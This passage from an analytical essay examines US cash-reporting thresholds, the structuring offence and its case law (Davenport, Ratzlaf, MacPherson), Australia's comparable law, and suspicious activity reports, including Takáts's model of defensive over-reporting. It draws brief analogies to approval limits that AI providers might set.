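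Koh also held that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully by ignoring what the order would cost businesses. The government's only evidence that it had considered the cost was a heavily redacted draft memo dated "March XX", and its lawyers could not explain the missing date. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the shop had not shown that the order would cause it irreparable harm. The court did not decide whether a $200 threshold helps catch launderers, or whether it violates the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

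FinCEN had meanwhile replaced the order with one that set a $1,000 threshold, and extended it to parts of Arizona and later New Mexico. It dropped California and Arizona when it renewed the order in September 2026, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Gomez. Federal judges in San Antonio and El Paso had also blocked the rule for the businesses that sued there, and another Texas challenge was before the Fifth Circuit. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the renewed order covers ZIP codes in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico until 1 March 2027.

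Attempts to lower thresholds nationally have not gone well either. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to make firms keep records of some cross-border transfers starting at $250 instead of $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* describes the proposal as six years old and controversial.

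### Moving to another counter

The San Diego case also contains evidence of displacement, where people respond to a rule by moving the same activity elsewhere. During the week the order was in force, Gomez explained it to customers in the shop, and about 50 to 60% of them took their business away. Some said they would go to shops in other ZIP codes. A comparable business outside the covered area was a five-minute drive away, and one customer said a shop outside the area had phoned to invite him over. Another San Diego business reported a similar loss, and businesses in Texas also described declines.

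This evidence comes from businesses that were trying to stop the order, covers only a short period, and doesn't show what launderers did. Many of the shop's customers had low incomes and no bank account, and some feared that the report would put them on a list of criminals. Still, if people cashing a paycheck would go elsewhere to avoid a form, someone with drug money would have a much stronger reason to do so. The Treasury's 1989 warning looks right, and publishing a list of scattered ZIP codes made it easy to go elsewhere.

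The same problem would arise if one AI provider required approval for a kind of request that its competitors handled without it. Users could switch providers without travelling, so a strict limit would work best if all providers of comparable systems applied it.

### How people respond to a published number

A lower threshold makes splitting more work and gives tellers more chances to notice something, because the launderer has to make more deposits. Splitting $1 million in cash takes at least 100 deposits if each must stay within a $10,000 threshold, 34 if the threshold is $30,000, and 14 if it is the inflation-adjusted figure of about $73,000.

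Investigators made a similar point when GAO interviewed them. Most of their agencies emphasised that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to avoid it. Many officials thought this helped, because it pushed criminals into conduct that banks could report as suspicious. On this view, the CTR rule can be useful even when no CTR is filed. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

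But those figures count only suspected cases, and a shop that takes in $9,000 a day can appear to be splitting deposits. A better measure would be bunching, meaning an unusual number of transactions just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. CTRs cannot show this because they cover only totals above $10,000. A researcher would need banks' records of smaller deposits, and would have to distinguish deliberate splitting from the ordinary takings of businesses in that range.

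Bankers also told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones because they are uncomfortable giving the personal information the form requires. Breaking it up may be a crime, and it obliges the bank to file a SAR describing the customer's behaviour in writing. A customer who splits a lawful deposit for privacy can therefore end up in a more damaging report than the one they were trying to avoid.

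Lowering the limit would discourage splitting less for an AI system than for cash deposits, because software would handle the extra requests. It would also make every honest user whose work crosses the lower limit wait for approval. Keeping the limit secret would not help for long, because a user could find it by sending steadily larger requests until one was held for approval.

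## The crime of structuring and the intent it requires

A customer who knows the reporting threshold can stay below it wherever the Treasury sets it, so Congress created the structuring offence to cover such customers. Because the offence depends on why the customer split the cash, most of the argument since 1987 has been about what the government must prove about the customer's state of mind and how it can prove it.

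### What the statute forbids

Section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, still contains the three prohibitions from 1986, on preventing a report, causing a false one and structuring. They apply only to someone acting "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement. Attempting any of these acts is the same offence as succeeding, and so is helping someone else to structure.

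The statute doesn't define "structure", but a Treasury regulation does. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, quotes the definition. It covers anyone who conducts or tries to conduct cash transactions to evade a CTR, alone, with others or on their behalf. The definition is much wider than the aggregation rule:

| | When a bank must add transactions together | When a customer commits structuring |
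|---|---|---|
| Amount | The total exceeds $10,000 | Each transaction can be of any amount |
| Institutions | One bank, including all its domestic branches | One or more |
| Period | One business day | One or more days |
| State of mind | The bank knows that the transactions are by or for one person | The customer acts for the purpose of evading a report |

FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on each of several days to avoid a CTR. This is structuring even though the bank does not add the deposits together. *4.26.13.1 Overview*, a section of an IRS manual, explains that the Treasury deliberately wrote the definition of structuring to reach beyond one day and one institution, but did not intend to give banks more to report.

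A single transaction can be enough for a structuring conviction. FinCEN describes a customer who handed a teller two stacks of $10,000 for two different accounts. When the teller began to prepare a currency transaction report, the customer took $100 out of each stack and then deposited only $9,900. The court convicted him over that transaction. However, the total sum presumably has to be large enough to report, as the Senate Judiciary Committee said of the bill in 1986.

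Section 5324 also bans evading reports and records other than the CTR. Banks must identify customers who buy cashier's checks or money orders with $3,000 or more in cash, and splitting a purchase to avoid being identified is an offence. The section also covers cash payments to ordinary businesses, cash carried across the border and, since 2001, geographic targeting orders. Under the $200 order of March 2025, a customer who cashed a $300 paycheck in two parts to avoid the report would have committed a federal crime.

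The maximum prison sentence for structuring is five years. The maximum fine is $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, according to *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a guide by the law firm Federal Criminal Defense Advocates. The maximum sentence rises to ten years and the maximum fine doubles if the person was also breaking another federal law or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

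Structuring is a crime regardless of where the money came from. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man who made transactions of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks. A jury convicted him based on two transactions on a single day, although prosecutors never alleged that the cash came from crime.

### Ten deposits, one crime

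In November 1987, Ronald and Betty Davenport had about $100,000 in cash. Over two weeks they made ten deposits at several branches of two banks, each below $10,000, for a total of $81,500. Betty Davenport worked as a bank teller and had asked beforehand about cash reporting. But the couple made several deposits at the same bank on the same day, so the bank added those together and reported them, and the IRS sent an agent.

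The Davenports told the agent that the money was an inheritance from Ronald's father. Witnesses at the trial said the father had spent his last six months living in a car and died in poverty. The jury convicted the couple, and the judge sentenced each to twelve months in prison.

On appeal the couple argued that they had *avoided* the reporting rule, as a taxpayer may lawfully avoid a tax, and had not *evaded* it. Apart from their one slip, no bank had been required to report their deposits. Judge Posner rejected this argument in *United States v. Davenport* (1991). Section 5324 prohibits causing a bank to omit a required report, and Congress added the structuring clause to also prohibit splitting a sum so that no report is required. The aggregation rule's one-day limit, "what they thought was a safe haven", therefore did not protect the couple.

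The Davenports also said the source of the money was irrelevant, but Posner held that the jury could consider it as evidence of purpose, because people with stolen cash have more reason to hide it than people with an inheritance.

The Davenports did win dismissal of some charges. The government had charged them with conspiracy, with structuring the whole sum, and with ten further crimes, one for each deposit. Posner threw out the ten deposit charges. He reasoned that the law forbids structuring a transaction, and the Davenports had structured only one, the deposit of their $100,000. This was true even though the IRS caught them before they deposited the last $18,500. If every deposit were a crime, someone who split a sum into 100 parts would be ten times as guilty as someone who split the same sum into ten.

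Posner could not say that extra deposits made the conduct more dangerous. He considered, as a reason for counting each deposit, that more deposits usually means smaller ones, which a bank may be less likely to add together. But more deposits also leave a longer paper trail and make an innocent explanation harder to believe.

The Tenth Circuit followed *Davenport* and reversed one of David Dashney's two convictions, as Judge Moore later recounted. More recently, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the sentence of Antuane King, whom a Chicago jury had convicted on two counts. King had made at least 37 deposits below $10,000 at seven institutions in 2015 and 2016 and used the money to buy three houses.

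Posner's approach is easy to apply to a fixed sum of cash. It is harder to apply to a shop that takes in cash every day, because a prosecutor could treat a year of deposits as one plan or each week's takings as a separate transaction. The approach suits software that splits one AI project into thousands of requests, since the harm comes from the project and not from the number of requests.

### Ratzlaf and his $9,500 checks

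By 1993, ten federal appeals courts had agreed that structuring required a purpose to evade, meaning that the customer knew banks report cash transactions above $10,000 and acted to prevent a report. Only the First Circuit also required the customer to know that structuring was illegal, or to be reckless about whether it was.

The case that brought this disagreement to the U.S. Supreme Court began at the High Sierra Casino in Nevada on 20 October 1988, when a blackjack player named Waldemar Ratzlaf ended up owing the casino $160,000. The casino gave him a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash and told the staff that he did not want a written report of the payment. They explained that they had to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and sent an employee with him to local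 banks.

The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought separate checks for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, one for each of them, and cancelled when they heard the bank would have to file a report. He used the checks to pay $76,000 of the debt. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee who had gone with them.

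Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty and split the cash to avoid it. He argued that the government also had to prove he knew splitting was illegal. The trial judge had told the jury that the government did not have to prove this, and the jury convicted him. In January 1994, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

Ginsburg's majority opinion relied on the word "willfully". Section 5324 already required a purpose to evade, but a separate section set the penalty, and it punished anyone "willfully violating" the Act. If willfulness meant no more than a purpose to evade, the word would add nothing to the structuring offence, and Ginsburg thought judges should be especially slow to ignore a word that helps define a crime. She read appeals court decisions applying the same penalty to the Act's other duties as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. She concluded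 that a customer structures willfully only if he knows that structuring is itself illegal.

The government replied that anyone who splits cash to avoid a report already shows a bad purpose. Ginsburg answered with the example of a small business owner who knows that the IRS can see CTRs and, to reduce the risk of an audit, takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of more than $10,000 once a week. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the owner could be prosecuted without a special exemption. Ginsburg also mentioned people who fear that a report will attract burglars, or who want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

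American law often lets people split other transactions to avoid a tax or a reporting requirement. Besides the stamp-tax example from 1873, Ginsburg mentioned the many taxpayers who give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day. The gifts fall in different tax years, so the giver lawfully avoids reporting them. Someone who knew this might well assume that splitting cash deposits was lawful too.

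Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, started from the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. He thought the majority had misread the earlier cases because most of them involved people who had a duty to report. A bank that knows it must file a report, and deliberately doesn't, inevitably knows it is breaking the law, but a customer can know about the bank's duty without knowing he has any duty himself. He thought the earlier cases had required only knowledge of the reporting rule, and that this was enough for customers too. Anyone who splits cash to stop a report is at least aware that the government regulates large cash transactions.

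Blackmun doubted that the shopkeeper would be guilty at all, because a person who has legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits, or whose deposits are truly separate, is not structuring them to evade reporting. But this changes Ginsburg's example, in which the shopkeeper makes two trips to keep her deposits out of the reports. Blackmun's better argument was that one extreme case could not justify adding a requirement for everyone, including a man who had gone from bank to bank turning a bag of cash into $9,500 checks.

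Blackmun also warned that prosecution would become "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg disagreed because prosecutors already had to prove that a customer knew about the bank's duty, and a jury could infer knowledge of the customer's own duty from conduct in the same way.

In 1988, the Treasury proposed procedures for banks to notify customers that structuring was illegal, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989. Such notices would have made it much easier for the government to prove that defendants knew the law. If Ratzlaf had received one along with the warnings about CTRs, he would have had little basis for claiming he didn't know structuring was a crime.

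### Congress removes the word

The ruling caused immediate trouble for prosecutors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its criminal law manual. Most courts had not required evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, so investigators had generally not collected it, and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Courts also applied the ruling to earlier convictions, and convicted defendants began to file petitions.

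Within nine months, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, which omitted the word "willfully" and took effect on 23 September 1994. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that, for later offences, prosecutors only have to prove that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report.

A customer who has never heard of the $10,000 rule still can't be guilty of structuring, however odd the deposits look, because nobody can set out to prevent a report without knowing that it is required. But the customer's reason for wanting to prevent the report doesn't matter. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Tipton* (1995) that even under *Ratzlaf*'s stricter rule, the government did not have to prove any "nefarious purpose". It was enough that the defendants knew that they were helping others to structure and that structuring was unlawful.

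### How juries infer purpose from deposits

Few customers explain to a teller why they are splitting their cash, so prosecutors usually have to prove intent from the deposits themselves. Courts have let juries draw strong conclusions from this evidence.

*United States v. Simon* (1996) was one test of the old rule. In July 1989, Mark Simon, a stockbroker, made 14 cash deposits totaling more than $130,000 in about a week, at eight Citibank branches in and around New York. He admitted wanting to avoid CTRs but denied knowing that this was a crime. The jury convicted him, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Judge Meskill reasoned that a man who travels to so many branches may be trying to hide the splitting as well as the cash, which suggests that he knows splitting is illegal. The jury could also consider that stockbrokers have to file CTRs themselves.

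Judge Winter dissented because all 14 deposits went into one account in Simon's own name. Banks total the deposits in an account every day, so Citibank was bound to notice, and its reports of the daily totals led to Simon's arrest. Winter could not see why someone who knew that splitting was a crime would do it so openly. He thought Simon had behaved more like someone who believed a transaction's form would matter more than its substance, as it sometimes does in tax law.

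Winter's explanation fits the facts better. Still, the verdict shows that convictions remained possible after *Ratzlaf*. The deposits themselves could be enough to meet even the stricter standard, though the same evidence may also have been consistent with a man who did not know the law.

The Second Circuit went further under the amended law in Judge Raggi's opinion in *United States v. MacPherson* (2005). William MacPherson, a New York City police officer who also owned rental properties, made 32 cash deposits totaling $258,100 at three banks between September 2000 and January 2001. None was above $10,000. On six days he visited all three banks and deposited exactly $9,000 at each.

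The government did not claim that the money came from crime. In 1998 and 1999, while an injured man was suing him for $2.5 million, MacPherson had withdrawn $220,000 in cash, apparently to keep it out of the man's reach. He settled the suit for $27,000 in September 2000 and began depositing cash that month, when he no longer had an obvious reason to hide the money. Nobody could testify that he knew about CTRs. The jury convicted him anyway, but the trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence.

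Judge Raggi restored the verdict. The government had to prove that MacPherson split the cash into smaller deposits, that he knew banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and that he intended to evade that requirement. She held that a pattern of deposits "may, by itself" allow a jury to infer the knowledge and the intent. MacPherson had made 32 small deposits when a few large ones would have been far less trouble, and avoiding the reports was the natural explanation. The government did not have to prove why he wanted to avoid them.

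The defendant already had the cash, which strengthened the case against him. Raggi noted that he had not earned it over those four months, so gradual earnings could not explain his repeated trips to the bank. His earlier withdrawals also counted against him. Citibank had filed four CTRs on them, and a bank manager testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer present, which suggested that he knew about the reporting requirement.

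The amounts do not have to be close to $10,000. Raggi relied on an earlier case in which a group spent $117,000 on more than a hundred money orders for $1,000 each, at banks across New York City. The court in that case accepted that the defendant might not have known about the reporting rule, but left that question to the jury.

Other authorities have been more careful about inferring intent. In a 1993 case that MacPherson cited, a customer brought $16,700 to a bank, and the teller said that a deposit above $10,000 required a "form". The customer deposited $3,000 and brought in the rest in small amounts over the next two days. The Sixth Circuit threw out the case because the teller had not explained what the form was, so there was no evidence that the customer intended to keep anything from the government. Raggi did not decide whether she agreed, since there was more evidence against MacPherson.

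FFIEC also warns bank examiners that if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank should not assume this is structuring. It should look at the customer's history and find out more. This advice concerns what a bank should suspect, not what a jury may find, but it shows that two such deposits alone are weak evidence of structuring.

### Australia puts the burden on the defendant

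Australia requires reports on cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, and its law makes the jury's inference about purpose part of the structuring offence. The offence is in section 142 of AUSTRAC's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006* (2024), a compilation of the amended Act from the country's financial intelligence agency. The accused must have taken part in two or more transactions too small to report, or caused someone else to do so. It must also be "reasonable to conclude" that the accused arranged them for the sole or dominant purpose of avoiding a report.

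The Act requires the court to consider the value of each transaction, their total value, the period they covered, the time between them, where they happened, and any explanation the accused has given. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 300 penalty units, or both.

In Australia, the accused has a defence if they can prove that avoiding the report was not the sole or dominant purpose. This is a legal burden, which means they must show that it is more likely than not. In the United States, the prosecution must prove purpose beyond reasonable doubt, however suspicious the deposits look.

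The difference matters in doubtful cases. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that a defendant split her cash to avoid reports. An American jury should acquit, since a 30% chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt. An Australian jury could convict, because it could find it reasonable to conclude that she was avoiding reports, and she would not have proved otherwise. But the Australian offence is narrower when motives are mixed, because the Act gives a defence to someone who wanted to avoid reports but made separate deposits mainly for another reason.

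Australian cases can look much like Ginsburg's example. AUSTRAC describes an offender who made 28 cash deposits of A$9,500 into a personal credit card account, often two on the same day, and structured more than A$2.5 million over five years. It is hard to think of a business reason for making two such deposits in one day. A court fined him A$7,000 and ordered him to pay a penalty of more than A$1 million.

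### The shopkeeper under four standards

Ginsburg's shopkeeper is a harder case because there are ordinary reasons for going to the bank twice a week. Imagine three shops that each take in $19,000 in cash a week and deposit $9,500 on Tuesday and $9,500 on Friday. The first owner's insurer limits the cash she may keep on the premises. The second knows about CTRs and splits her deposits to reduce the risk of an audit, but doesn't know that this is a crime. The third does the same after reading a notice that it is. If the courts learn the truth about each of them, the results are:

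| The owner's reason for two deposits | Pattern alone | Reasonable inference (Australia) | Purpose to evade (US since 1994) | Knowledge of illegality (*Ratzlaf*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance limit | Guilty | Not guilty, but she may have to prove it | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Fear of an audit, unaware that splitting is a crime | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Fear of an audit, aware that splitting is a crime | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

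If the law punished the pattern alone, courts would not have to determine intent. That would also make it the simplest standard to apply to the users of an AI system. But it would convict an owner who kept deposits small because of an insurance limit and was not hiding anything. It could also miss real evasion if the pattern were too specific. For example, a rule against repeated deposits just below $10,000 would not catch a hundred money orders for $1,000.

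The Australian standard protects the shop owner only if she can show why she made two trips. This requirement has some logic, since she knows her reasons better than a prosecutor does, and an insurance policy would settle the matter. But an owner who was nervous about keeping cash in the shop may have no document to produce, so the standard is hardest on honest people who keep poor records.

If the crime requires only a purpose to evade reporting, the owner who fears an audit is guilty even if she has paid all her taxes. Whether she should be depends on what the law is for. If it exists to catch launderers, a prison sentence of up to five years looks far too harsh for her. But if it exists to ensure that the Treasury receives reports, she has deprived it of about 52 a year, even if her reason was honest.

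The American standard also has a practical weakness. After *MacPherson*, a prosecutor could show a jury 104 deposits of $9,500 made in a year and ask it to infer the purpose. The owner with the insurance limit would have a good answer, because her cash came in gradually and MacPherson's did not, but she would find the identical amounts harder to explain. A shop's takings vary from week to week, so her deposits should vary too if she deposits whatever is in the till. Depositing exactly $9,500 every time suggests that she chose the figure, which is better evidence of purpose than the number of deposits.

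Requiring knowledge of illegality protects the owner who never suspected that splitting transactions was a crime. It would also protect a drug dealer who had never heard of the offence from this charge, and it gives everyone a reason not to ask about the law. Much of that problem comes from the government's own choices. Winter pointed out in *Simon* that the government had refused to have banks post the law, presumably so that it could watch people who broke it unknowingly and trace their cash. Travellers carrying cash across the border did get notices, which helped to prove that a defendant had acted willfully in a 1979 case that Ginsburg cited. A similar notice at the bank counter would have warned honest shopkeepers and made it much harder for dishonest ones to plead ignorance.

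## Suspicious activity reports

A bank sees a customer's deposits one at a time, whereas a jury in a structuring case sees them all together. A customer who deposits $6,000 in cash every Tuesday and $5,000 every Wednesday deposits $572,000 in a year without triggering a CTR. To catch this, someone has to compare deposits across days and judge what the customer is doing. Banks must do this because they have a separate duty to file SARs.

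### When a bank must file

The duty covers any transaction that a customer makes or attempts at the bank, provided that it "involves or aggregates at least $5,000", according to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. The bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does;
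- the customer designed the transaction to evade a requirement of the Bank Secrecy Act;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

A bank must therefore file a suspicious activity report if it thinks a customer is splitting deposits to avoid CTRs, even if it has no doubt that the money comes from honest wages.

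The $5,000 threshold covers any kind of funds or assets, and the rule sets no period for adding transactions together. Fifteen cash deposits of $400 over three weeks total $6,000, so the bank must report them if it suspects that one of the grounds for reporting applies. A customer could keep the total below $5,000, but that much cash would not have required a CTR even as a single deposit. The bank may also file a report voluntarily below the threshold.

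"Reason to suspect" is a stricter test for banks than the actual knowledge that the CTR rule requires. A bank whose records show an obvious pattern can break the SAR rule even if nobody there suspected anything.

The rule doesn't define suspicion much further. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, says the vagueness is deliberate. Launderers can easily plan around a published threshold but not around a bank's judgement, and banks have to keep learning how launderers work. The vagueness also means that honest customers can't tell where the line is.

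Judgement does not help much when each bank sees only one harmless deposit. A 2001 law lets institutions that register with FinCEN share information about possible laundering, and more than 7,200 had registered by fiscal year 2025. About 65,500 SARs that year mentioned such sharing, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is only 1.4% of the total, so most SARs are probably still based on what one institution saw.

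The bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects the facts that call for one, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The rule does not require the bank to stop the transaction.

### Secrecy and protection from lawsuits

Neither the bank nor its staff may tell the customer about a SAR or disclose anything that would reveal that one exists. If someone subpoenas a SAR for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. Government officials may not release a SAR for a private lawsuit either.

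FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, gives the reasons for keeping SARs confidential. If a suspect learns about a SAR, the suspect may frustrate the investigation, banks may become reluctant to file, and the people who filed may be in danger.

The ban covers the report but not the facts behind it. A bank may discuss dates and amounts with a customer, ask where the money came from, or explain that it is closing an account because of suspicious activity. It may do this even if the customer could reasonably guess that it has filed a SAR. The regulators issued the statement after people asked how banks could keep customers informed during fraud investigations.

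Because the bank is free to ask questions, it can ask the shopkeeper why she deposits $9,500 twice a week. If her insurance policy explains the deposits, the bank may have no reason to file a report. But the same question would warn a launderer that the bank had noticed the deposits.

The law also protects a bank and its employees from liability to the customer or anyone else for filing a SAR and keeping it secret. Few banks would report customers on suspicion if each mistake could lead to a lawsuit. But a customer reported by mistake may never find out, and has little chance of correcting the record. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, was once the subject of a false money-laundering report.

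Banks therefore have an incentive to file too many SARs, because an unnecessary one takes some staff time while a missing one can lead to a large penalty. In the mid-2000s, Riggs Bank paid $25 million and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file SARs. Banks can protect themselves through defensive filing, or reporting doubtful cases mainly to avoid a penalty for missing one.

### The crying wolf model

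Takáts built a mathematical model of defensive filing and named the problem after the boy who cried wolf. In the model, a bank monitors a money transfer, receives a signal that the transfer is or isn't suspicious, and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

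The values in the last column below are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Probability that a transfer is laundering | 1% |
| δ | Probability that the bank's signal is right | 90% |
| m | Bank's cost of monitoring a transfer | $20 |
| c | Bank's cost of filing a report | $50 |
| ρh | Benefit to society of prosecuting a case of laundering | $120,000 |
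| I | Probability that an investigation finds the truth | The government chooses |
| k | Scale of investigation costs, which are kI² | $10,000 |
| F | Fine for unreported laundering | The government chooses |

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 transfers are laundering. The bank's signal marks nine of these as suspicious, but it also marks 99 of the 990 honest transfers. If the bank reports only the transfers marked suspicious, it files 108 reports, and one in 12 is correct.

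The government gets the best value by setting its effort in proportion to the probability of laundering, *q*, given what it has seen:

> I = qρh / 2k

For a reported transfer, *q* is one in 12, so the government investigates hard enough to have a 50% chance of finding the truth. For an unreported transfer, *q* is one in 892, and the chance is about 0.7%. Together these investigations catch about 4.5 of the 10 cases.

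Now consider a transfer that does not look suspicious. The bank will report it anyway if the expected fine for staying silent is larger than the cost of filing:

> q₀ × I₀ × F > c

Here *q*₀ and *I*₀ are the values for an unreported transfer. With the example's figures, the bank starts reporting every transfer once the fine passes about $6.6 million. It then files 1,000 reports, of which one in 100 is right, and the reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate. The government's best response is a 6% effort on every transfer, which catches 0.6 of the 10 cases, the same number it would catch if the bank filed no reports.

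Fines can also be too low. Below about $420,000, the bank would do better not to monitor and to risk the fine. As the fine increases, the number of prosecutions therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Takáts calls an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to revenue.

One counterintuitive result is that the government should lower the fine for failing to report if laundering becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating harder, including transfers that the bank did not report, which raises the bank's expected fine for not reporting. A higher penalty on top of that could lead the bank to report everything.

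Cheaper reports make over-reporting worse. If software cuts the cost of filing from $50 to $5, the range of fines that work shrinks to between about $340,000 and $660,000. A fine of $2 million, which worked well before, now makes the bank report everything. At $2 a report, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report every transfer. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each SAR and returning the money to the industry as a whole. He also suggests lower fines, and a period without fines for banks that report well.

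An AI provider would face an extreme form of the same problem, because software could flag a request to human approvers at almost no cost. If the provider were liable for every dangerous request it missed but faced no penalty for false alarms, it would have good reason to flag nearly everything.

### Evidence for and against the model

These results depend on the assumptions that the bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, that nobody can later reconstruct how suspicious the transfer looked at the time, and that the government punishes missed cases but not false alarms. Takáts also assumes that banks report honestly, so the model doesn't cover a bank that wants to keep a launderer's business.

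His evidence comes from the United States around 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct they reported was suspicious.

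This fits the model but doesn't prove it. Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, which nobody can measure well. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. He describes his policy ideas as suggestions for debate because the evidence was scattered.

FinCEN's warning is stronger evidence, since it describes the banks' motive directly. Twenty years later, John Hurley, the Treasury official in charge of financial crime, similarly told a conference that regulatory pressure had produced more and more "not so useful" SARs (O'Donoghue, 2025).

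By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used data from the Bank of Italy and Italy's anti-money-laundering authority to compare Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

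The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point. Italian banks may not have reached that point. The result shows that a rise in filings after a crackdown is not enough to prove defensive filing, so the American filing figures are weaker evidence of it than they seem.

The model's weakest assumption is probably that the government learns nothing from a SAR except that it exists. A real SAR contains a written account of what happened, which helps investigators prioritize reports. Investigators also search SARs by name once they have a suspect. An extra million reports could cause investigators to miss an urgent warning when they have to read through the reports, but would do much less harm when they search a database.

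### How many SARs there are and how many investigators use

Financial institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN. GAO counted 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year, equal to about a fifth of the SARs filed in 2023, although one SAR can list several kinds of activity.

FinCEN reports that agencies searched its data 63.9 million times in 2025. Investigators therefore search the data routinely, but the total includes searches that found nothing, as well as searches of CTRs and other reports. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports that the agency's criminal investigation branch ran 2.2 million searches of SARs and 1.0 million of CTRs.

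The IRS branch also found at least one Bank Secrecy Act report connected to the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases it opened. Some of these reports may have added nothing to the case, since a suspect may simply run a business that handles a lot of cash. Only 11.7% of the branch's investigations began with a report. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR, so SARs started about one in ten of its investigations.

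Anthony (2026), who writes for the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, uses the same data in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* to argue that the system doesn't work. He estimates from earlier years that the IRS branch opened 2,631 investigations in 2025, and concludes that only around 275 of them started with a report, although 28.7 million reports were filed.

That comparison is unfair because the 275 cases all began with a SAR, while the 28.7 million reports include 21.5 million CTRs and several other kinds. Counting cases that began with any kind of report would give about 308. Counting only SARs gives about one IRS investigation for every 17,500 filed, which is still very few. But the IRS is only one of 464 agencies that can search the data through FinCEN's tool, and this figure leaves out any cases other agencies opened.

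FinCEN gives the number of SARs that named people the FBI was investigating in five programmes, which cover financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and foreign criminal organisations. The total is about 20,000, or 0.4% of the SARs filed that year. This is a better measure of how many SARs matter to the FBI's current work than the 5,957 arrests FinCEN also mentions, because a report may not have contributed to an arrest "tied to" it. But a SAR that names nobody under investigation could still start a case later, and FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI investigations began with a report.

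A follow-up inquiry from law enforcement is the only sign a bank can easily see that a SAR was useful. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. Among the banks that tracked these inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to one. This figure probably understates use, since an investigator can read a SAR without contacting the bank. It also comes from an industry that wants to file fewer reports.

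Surveys of investigators give far more favourable results. About 1,400 people who search FinCEN's data answered its 2025 survey, and 86% said that the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN acknowledges that the low response rate may make the results less useful. The 86% and the IRS's 11.7% could both be true, since an investigator who opened one case in ten because of a report would say yes to the survey. Anthony thinks the two figures conflict, but his better objection is that people who get information free will naturally say that they value it.

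GAO found that most agencies could have used SARs in place of CTRs. This suggests that SARs are more valuable than CTRs, although it doesn't show how many SARs the agencies need.

Anthony also makes a privacy argument that does not depend on the exact numbers. If reports mostly help after investigators have a suspect, the government could get a warrant for that person's records and leave everyone else's alone. He recalls a former FinCEN director saying the FBI found the data useful mainly for checking a suspect's name and address.

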